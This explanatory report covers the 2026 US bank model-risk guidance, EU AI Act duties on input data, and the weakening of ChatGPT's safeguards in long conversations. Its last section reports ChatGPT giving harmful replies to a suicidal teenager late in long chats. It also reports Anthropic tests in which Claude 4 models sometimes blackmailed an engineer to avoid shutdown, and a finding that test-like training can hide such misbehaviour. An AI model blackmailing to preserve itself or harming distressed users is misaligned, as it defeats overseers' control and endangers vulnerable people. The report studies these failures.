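On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued SR 26-2, which accompanies the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies kept effective challenge and the three parts of validation: examining the design, monitoring the model in use and comparing its predictions with outcomes. Banks should still validate vendors' models, even without access to the code. But the agencies removed much of the detail. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* lists the term "model owner", the annual review and the board's explicit duties among the deletions.

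| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks concerned | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its importance |
| Independence | Validators generally neither build nor use the model | Enough independence to be objective; the quality of the review matters more than the organisation chart |
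| Vendor models | Detailed steps, including a plan for losing the vendor | Understand the model, validate it and monitor its results |
| Failure to follow the guidance | Written as what banks "should" do | No supervisory criticism for this alone |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

SR 11-7 was also guidance, not regulation, but the new text explicitly sets no enforceable standards. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. A footnote in SR 26-2 explains that regulators may still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. An examiner can therefore still act if weak validation has led to dangerous lending. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, imposes binding duties on some credit scoring.

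The agencies say they drew on 15 years of supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modelling. They say checks should match the risk a model poses, and argue that smaller banks' own controls are usually suitable for their models, although the guidance may still matter to a small bank that relies heavily on complex ones. There is a good case for this, because reviewing a minor model every year takes validators away from models that could cause large losses. A small bank may also have too few defaults for an annual test to be informative.

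But the change may weaken validators, who need influence to challenge a model effectively. A validator who wants to restrict a profitable model can no longer point to an annual review that regulators expect. The agencies warned in 2011 that validation is especially important in good times, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic. Banks are also most likely to put off an optional review in good times. The $30 billion threshold creates a similar problem, because a small bank that buys its models may have less expertise to judge them.

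The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdraws the 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, and SR 26-2 does not mention population stability reports. Banks may well keep producing these reports out of habit.

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI because such systems are "novel and rapidly evolving", and left each bank to choose suitable controls. Traditional machine-learning models remain covered. The exclusion is understandable, since the usual checks compare a numerical prediction with a later outcome, and a chatbot that answers customers' questions provides neither. As a result, the agencies now offer more specific advice on checking a simple scorecard than on checking a language model that summarises loan applications. They said in April that they planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

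## The EU AI Act: the duty follows control of the input data

The European Union's AI Act, unlike the US bank guidance, makes some checks on a model's inputs legal duties. It divides these duties between the provider, which is the Act's term for the developer, and the deployer. A large company that neglects its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

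These duties concern high-risk systems. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. In July 2026 the EU postponed their start to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### What each side must do

Four articles set out most of the provider's duties. Article 10 requires the data used to train, validate and test the system to be relevant and sufficiently representative for its intended purpose, and to take account of the geographical and other settings it is meant for. Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that could affect it and, "when appropriate", specifications for the input data. Article 15 requires the system to be suitably accurate and robust throughout its life. After the sale, Article 72 requires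 the provider to keep collecting and analysing performance data, some of which may come from deployers.

The European Commission's online text of *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer must follow the instructions and use them to monitor the system. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the vendor and the authorities. Paragraph 4 also requires the deployer to ensure that input data are "relevant and sufficiently representative in view of the intended purpose", but only "to the extent the deployer exercises control over the input data".

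### A German hiring tool in Poland

Suppose a vendor trains a CV-screening tool on applications to German companies, and a Polish employer buys it to rank 2,000 applicants a year. German university grades run from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 (fail), while Polish ones run from 5.0 (best) to 2.0 (fail), so a 4.0 is a bare pass in Germany but a good grade in Poland. If the tool has learned to rank applicants with lower numbers higher, it will place strong Polish graduates below weak ones.

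This is a concept shift, because the same input now corresponds to a different outcome. A detector of unusual inputs might flag a Polish 5.0, since nobody graduates in Germany with that grade, but a 4.0 is a passing grade there, so it would not stand out.

| Party | What it can see | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The German training data, its own test results and whatever customers report | Use suitable data, state limits, keep the tool accurate, monitor it after sale |
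| Employer | The Polish applications, and how the people it hires turn out | Follow the instructions, monitor the tool, check the input data it controls |
| Applicant | One application and its result | Nothing, but the employer must say that it uses the tool |
| Authority | Documents and logs that it obtains from the others | Enforce the rules |

The vendor defines the tool's intended purpose, which largely determines who must notice the problem. If the vendor offers the tool for recruitment anywhere in the EU, Article 10 requires data suited to Poland, and the failure is mainly the vendor's. If the vendor offers it only for German applications, the employer breaks the instructions by using it in Poland. The vendor can therefore shift much of the responsibility to its customers by defining the purpose narrowly, but it loses the market in each country it excludes.

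The employer is better placed to notice this fault, because a recruiter who read a few dozen low-ranked applications would probably spot it. Waiting for outcomes would take too long, since an employer that hires 20 people a year would need 30 years to collect about 600, the number needed in the earlier example of error monitoring. Like a bank, it would also not learn how the applicants it rejected would have performed. It would be better for recruiters to score a random sample of applications without seeing the tool's ranking. This would measure agreement with recruiters rather than success in the job, but it would catch the grading error.

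Article 26 does not specifically require that check, and many employers may not think of it. Sharma's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes readiness assessments at about a dozen organisations that use AI. Many deployers assumed that the hard part was the vendor's job. Few could produce a record of how they used each high-risk system, and they often had no answer when asked when they would suspend one. The sample is small, and Sharma assesses such companies professionally, but the pattern resembles that in US hospitals, many of which had not tested their models locally.

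### If the instructions do not mention the problem

If the vendor's instructions don't mention countries or grading scales, the vendor has probably broken Article 13, since a foreign grading scale is a foreseeable cause of errors. But this doesn't help the employer notice the fault, because the employer must monitor the system based on the instructions, which give it no reason to look at grades.

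Paragraph 4 still applies, so the employer must judge for itself whether the applications it feeds in suit the tool. The duty to suspend use is weaker protection because it starts only when the employer has "reason to consider" that the tool may present a risk, which the Act ties to health, safety and fundamental rights. Discrimination against people with Polish degrees could qualify, but merely ranking applicants badly might not. An employer that never reads the rejected applications is also less likely to find such a reason.

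### If the vendor runs the data pipeline

Now suppose applicants upload their CVs to the vendor's website. The vendor's software extracts the grades and sends the employer only a ranked list. The employer controls where it advertises, but not how the software reads a CV. The Act does not define "control", but on a natural reading the employer's duty under paragraph 4 covers only what it can influence, such as whether it advertises only on a site that few older people use.

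Paragraph 4 does not transfer the rest of the duty to the vendor. The vendor still has its general duties under Articles 15 and 72, which largely overlap with that duty but don't mention the customer's input data. This arrangement makes checking easier in one respect, because the vendor holds both the German training data and the Polish applications and could run a two-sample test on them. But the vendor doesn't know whom the employer hired or how they performed unless the employer tells it. The employer must keep the system's logs for at least six months, but only those under its control, so it may have little evidence of its own.

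Assigning the duty to whoever controls the input data is sensible, since nobody can correct data they don't control. However, controlling the data doesn't mean knowing enough to judge it. An employer that uploads every CV itself has full control of the inputs but can't compare them with training data it has never seen.

### When the employer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a lower-risk system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer might do the last of these by setting up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants.

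An employer that used the German tool unchanged in Poland would more likely breach the instructions than become a provider. But a lawyer could argue otherwise, because the Act's definition of a substantial modification mentions a change of intended purpose.

The employer runs a greater risk if it tries to fix the tool by retraining it on Polish applications. This would be a substantial modification if the vendor's original assessment had not planned for it and it affected compliance with the Act's requirements. The employer would then have to meet the provider's duties on data, instructions, accuracy and monitoring. This could discourage local retraining, a useful remedy that Epic adopted for its sepsis model. A vendor can avoid the problem by including local retraining in its original assessment.

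The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, gives new providers more help by requiring the original vendor to supply technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and allow access for testing. The vendor is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer that remains a deployer is entitled to the instructions, but the amendment gives it no similar right of access for testing.

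### Representative of what?

Article 26 does not specify a test, threshold or frequency for checking input data. It also leaves unclear what the data should represent. If the data should represent the people applying for the job, the Polish employer complies by entering all the applications, even though the tool misreads them. If the data should resemble what the tool learned from, the employer needs information that only the vendor has. The reference to the intended purpose suggests that the data should represent the population the vendor had in mind, but the instructions may describe that population only as "job applicants".

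With a simple summary from the vendor, an employer could make the comparison. Suppose half of the German applicants had completed an apprenticeship, compared with 10% of the Polish ones. The population stability index for this one feature is 0.88, far above the threshold of 0.25 that banks customarily use. But the Act does not adopt this index or any other, and a high value would not show whether the ranking was wrong. The employer could run the comparison once, before buying the tool, or every week, and the Act does not specify which is enough.

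Some vagueness is reasonable in a law that covers both CV screening and medical devices, because no single threshold would suit both. The EU planned to supply the detail in technical standards and guidelines, most of which are late.

### The missing standards

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards, which the European Commission requested in ten areas. These include datasets, accuracy, robustness and quality management, which covers monitoring after sale. If a provider follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the burden of proving otherwise then falls on public authorities.

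The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the emergency measures they adopted in October 2025 to finish by the end of 2026. They will miss that target for at least some documents, because CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, the draft standard on logging, has an expected publication date of May 30, 2027.

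Only one of the requested standards, EN 18286 on quality management, has legal effect so far. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July, and it took effect on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers how a provider organises, controls and documents its work. Because it applies to every sector, the vendor is unlikely to find in it a limit on how much Polish applications may differ from German ones.

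CEN-CENELEC's draft *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI* could help more, because it is meant to provide metrics for how representative and relevant a dataset is. It was still under development in July 2026, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

Following even a full set of standards would not create a presumption that an employer had complied with Article 26. In the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*, the presumption of conformity covers Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for the system and so fall on the vendor. An employer could still use the metrics for datasets.

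Employers will therefore depend on the Commission's guidelines. The 2026 amendments require these to cover Article 26, but set no date for that part. According to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission's plans for 2026 included guidelines on deployers' duties, substantial modification and responsibilities along the supply chain. The Commission published a draft in May, more than three months late, but it covers only which systems are high-risk, as Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*.

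The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the provider's plan for monitoring after sale. The amendments replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2, 2027. The legislators argue that this lets providers fit monitoring to their own organisation. That is a fair point, but two vendors of similar tools may then monitor quite different things. The guidance may arrive only three months before the duties on recruitment tools begin.

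### The delay, and the tools it exempts

The high-risk duties were due to apply on August 2, 2026. The European Parliament approved a postponement on June 16, and the Council, which represents national governments, approved it on June 29. The final text appeared in the Official Journal on July 24 and entered into force three days later. It sets the new dates as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, whether or not the standards are ready.

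The amended Act also exempts many systems that are on the market before those dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If the vendor lawfully sells one copy of its CV tool in the EU in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements. The exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so an employer that buys an exempt tool in 2029 would have no duties under Article 26 either. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

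For checks on inputs, this exemption may matter more than the delay, because it depends on changes to the tool's design rather than to its inputs. Using an unchanged German tool in Poland would probably not end the exemption, but a major redesign to handle Polish grades might. Data-protection and discrimination law would still apply to the employer.

### Views on the division of duties

Most of the public argument has been about how much the Act demands and when, rather than how it divides the work. The legislators say that delays in standards and in setting up national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that European banks welcomed the postponement. Banks can also comply more easily than other deployers, because Article 26 treats them as having met the monitoring duty if they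 follow the governance rules in EU financial law.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act is too demanding for high-risk systems and that the amendments were largely cosmetic and only provided more time. Civil society groups, by contrast, urged EU leaders in November 2026 to back full enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The legislators acknowledged that deployers can cause bias themselves. A new Article 4a allows employers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to look for bias in a high-risk system. The Polish employer could use this to test whether the tool treats members of an ethnic minority unfairly, but the article expressly creates no obligation to do so.

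Supervision will also be split if the vendor built the tool on its own general-purpose model, with the EU's AI Office supervising the vendor and national authorities supervising the employer. Each would see only part of a problem caused by combining a German model with Polish data, so they would have to share what they find.

The standards also raise a dispute about who decides what counts as a sufficient check. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission how open and inclusive the drafting process was. On November 27, 2026, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness. The result matters to job applicants because a loose definition of "representative" would save vendors work but harm people whose CVs the tool misreads.

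## Safety training in long ChatGPT conversations

People use ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for homework, programming, medical questions and advice about their lives. The vendor of a CV-screening tool can say which applicants it suits because the tool has one job, but ChatGPT has no equivalent of that or of a car's operational design domain. OpenAI's stated conditions are broad. Users should be at least 13, and those under 18 need permission from a parent or guardian, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026).

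OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 26, 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules.

On the same day, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which then ran on the GPT-4o model.

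### Short tests and heavy use

A chatbot produces each reply from the conversation so far, so a late reply may depend on hundreds of earlier messages. Safety training adjusts the model using examples of good and bad replies. If nearly all of these examples come from short conversations, a long conversation is far from the source distribution even when its latest message is ordinary. Heavy use then causes a covariate shift towards long conversations, which the training covered poorly.

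OpenAI does not publish its safety-training conversations, but its test results suggest what it concentrated on. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for the Raines, infers from OpenAI's later publications that the company had tested GPT-4o mostly with single prompts. GPT-4o scored 100% on a test of whether it withheld self-harm instructions, but 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it with conversations of several turns. Some of this gap may have come from harder questions rather than longer conversations.

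Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT was very different from a single prompt. The complaint alleges that by March 2025 he averaged 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, and that he and the chatbot eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day. Fortune (2025) reports that he mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages as self-harm content.

### The same task, one piece at a time

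Models also do worse at ordinary tasks in conversations of several turns. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 test instructions into pieces. In one, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to make 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only how long Jay needs, then reveals the other facts one message at a time. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will say three hours instead of the correct five.

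The researchers ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task. As a control, they gave each model all the pieces in a single message. The table shows GPT-4o's scores on the four tasks whose answers are either right or wrong.

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python code | 88% | 83% | 61% |
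| Querying a database | 94% | 92% | 42% |
| Issuing software commands | 96% | 97% | 65% |
| School maths | 94% | 92% | 68% |

Scores barely changed in the control, so the rewording did little harm. Spreading the pieces over several turns lowered scores by an average of 39% across all models and tasks. The models could often still do the task, but much less consistently. Their near-best results (the 90th percentile of ten attempts) fell by 16%, while the gap between their near-best and near-worst results more than doubled. They tended to answer too early and then rely on their own wrong answers.

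The experiment shows that a model's single-turn score can be a poor predictor of its performance in conversation. It does not directly explain a safety failure after hundreds of messages, because it measured accuracy, not safety, and the effect appeared with as few as two turns.

Models from 2026 still have the problem. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, simulated users who also changed their minds and switched tasks, so their figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. GPT 5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school maths and from 86% to 80% on software repairs. The loss varied a lot by task. On the repairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only two points and DeepSeek V3.2 lost none.

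*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the second, although follow-up questions may be harder.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models misread what the user wants rather than lose ability, which fits the small drop in near-best results. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to answer a piecemeal request as they would answer the complete one, and the models recovered 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance.

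### Training on cases like the test

Developers could try to fix weak safeguards in long conversations by writing long test conversations and training the model on similar ones. Research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggests that this could raise the test score without making the model much safer in other situations.

Anthropic's Claude 4 models had another mismatch between training and use. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that put a model in a fictional dilemma, such as a chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. The Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed the engineer. Nearly all their safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, but in these tests they used software tools on their own.

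The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in dilemmas like those in the tests, and its rate of misbehaviour on the tests fell from 22% to 15%. When the example replies also explained the ethical reasons for the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without greatly reducing it.

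Training on quite different material worked better. In one dataset, users described their own ethical dilemmas and the model advised them. Training on this dataset lowered misbehaviour on the tests as much as the best set of imitation dilemmas did, using about one twenty-eighth as much text, and gave better results in an audit. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary training chats also helped, even though the model did not need the tools. Varying the length of training conversations might help in a similar way, but the study did not test this.

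### Why the usual checks fit badly

For a general-purpose model, it is unclear which data a two-sample test should treat as the source. The model learns first from a vast collection of text and then from much smaller sets of example conversations. Comparing users' chats with the first collection would show a large difference every week, because books and web pages are not chats. The example conversations would be a better reference for safety, but outsiders rarely have them.

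Software that detects unusual inputs can flag harmless requests, such as one for a Latin poem about tax law, and miss dangerous requests that look routine. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) notes that an ordinary-looking request can mean something different after earlier signs of distress. The Raines' complaint alleges, for example, that OpenAI's moderation software gave a self-harm risk score of 0% to a photograph Adam uploaded on the day he died, although he had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months.

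Unlike a bank, which eventually learns who repaid a loan, OpenAI also seldom learns what a user did after closing the app. OpenAI can have people or other models grade the replies, but the grades measure whether a reply followed its policy, which may be wrong.

### What OpenAI uses instead

OpenAI now tests its models on conversations drawn from real use. Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes the tests, which are typically very long conversations containing bad replies from past models. The tester checks whether the new model's next reply breaks policy. The table gives the share of acceptable replies from three successive versions of ChatGPT's faster model.

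| Test | August 2025 | October 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm instructions | 85.8% | 94.3% | 95.0% |
| Signs of psychosis or mania | 25.1% | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 68.8% | 98.6% | 94.5% |

OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the scores don't show how often models fail in everyday use. Choosing cases this way can also make a newer model look better than it is, because it may get some of the old failures right by chance. If a company trains on similar conversations, the warning from Kutasov and colleagues also applies.

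OpenAI therefore also measures how often bad replies occur in live use, which can reveal changes in how people use the model. Bad replies are rare, so changes in their rate are hard to detect. If one conversation in 10,000 contained a bad reply, OpenAI would need to grade about 3.5 million conversations with each of two models to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction. For the November model, early live measurements of mental-health replies showed a slight improvement while the test score fell, but OpenAI had little statistical confidence in that improvement.

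Other measures respond to the length or topic of a conversation. ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to models that reason longer before replying. Since 2026, a separate model has also written short, temporary notes about serious warning signs, which ChatGPT can use in later chats. OpenAI reports that its 2026 changes increased safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Without the starting rates, it is hard to tell how many failures remain.

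Monitoring a whole population for a rare danger produces many false alarms. The Decoder reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users, or about 1.2 million of 800 million people, show signs of suicidal thinking. A detector that found all of them but wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would raise about 8 million false alarms, and only about 13% of its alarms would be correct. That error rate may be acceptable if an alarm leads to a gentler reply, but not if it leads to a police visit. OpenAI said in 2025 that, to protect privacy, it did not refer self-harm cases to the police.

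### The lawsuits

The Raines claim that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn users. Their lawyers cite OpenAI's August 2025 statement as evidence that the company knew its safeguards weakened in long conversations. The failure-to-warn claim depends partly on when OpenAI learned this, because a company cannot easily excuse not warning users about a danger it already knew of.

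However, the complaint calls the account of weakening safeguards a "distraction". It alleges that OpenAI's guidelines originally required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, and that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced this rule with an instruction not to "change or quit the conversation". It adds that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange. If these allegations are right, longer tests alone would not have solved the problem, because the model was partly doing what its developer had asked. But the new guidelines also required ChatGPT to offer crisis resources and not to encourage self-harm, so both the instructions and the failure to follow them could have contributed.

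OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. Frequent referrals are compatible with the fault OpenAI has described, in which ChatGPT gives the right answer at first and a dangerous one later.

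Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on October 14 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful, and also of releasing models with too little safety testing, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Misleading claims may be easier to prove than the cause of one person's death. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want changes to ChatGPT as well as penalties and damages.

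OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for young users, including parental controls and break reminders, and wanted rules for the whole industry. The Raines' lawyers object that parents must find and turn on the controls themselves. Like Tesla's warnings, these controls leave part of the checking to people who cannot see how well the system is working. A parent may notice that a child spends hours on ChatGPT without noticing that its safeguards have weakened.

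### Businesses that build on the model

Many companies build chatbots on a model from OpenAI or a competitor. Suppose a bank builds one for customers who have fallen behind on their debts. The bank chooses the instructions, the documents the chatbot can search and the maximum length of a conversation, and it can read the transcripts, but it cannot inspect the model's safety training. OpenAI describes its break reminders and notes across chats as features of ChatGPT, so the bank should not assume that its chatbot has them. In the US, the bank would also get little help from its regulators, who left generative AI out of their 2026 guidance on models.

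The bank therefore has to test whole conversations, including long ones with distressed customers. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) examined systems that search documents before answering and found that the search method with the best single-turn results got worse by the largest amount over several turns. A bank that chose its system by single-turn scores could therefore pick the wrong one.

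Repeating what the customer has said helps somewhat. In the experiment by Laban and colleagues, GPT-4o averaged 59% on the four tasks in the table when it received one piece of the instructions per turn. Repeating all the earlier pieces at every turn raised this to 65%, and a full summary at the end raised it to 77%, well below the original 93%. A real chatbot doesn't know which message will be the last, so the gain from a final summary is hard to obtain.

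European law gives such a business a right to some information. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must supply documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. It must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and help them meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII sets the minimum contents:

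- the tasks the model is meant to perform and the kinds of system it can go into
- the acceptable-use policy, licence, release date and means of distribution
- the architecture, number of parameters, and technical requirements for integration
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- where applicable, the type and origin of the training, testing and validation data, and how the provider selected and prepared them

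These duties have applied since August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Providers of free, open-source models do not have to supply this documentation unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. All providers must publish a summary of the content they used for training, but a summary is not enough to run a two-sample test.

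The list requires providers to state the maximum length of a conversation the model can process, but does not expressly require a figure for how well its safeguards work at that length. A provider that knows they weaken should arguably disclose this as a limitation, because the general duty goes further than the list. But under Article 53, only companies that build AI systems are entitled to this documentation. Companies whose staff only use ChatGPT, teenagers and parents have no right to it.
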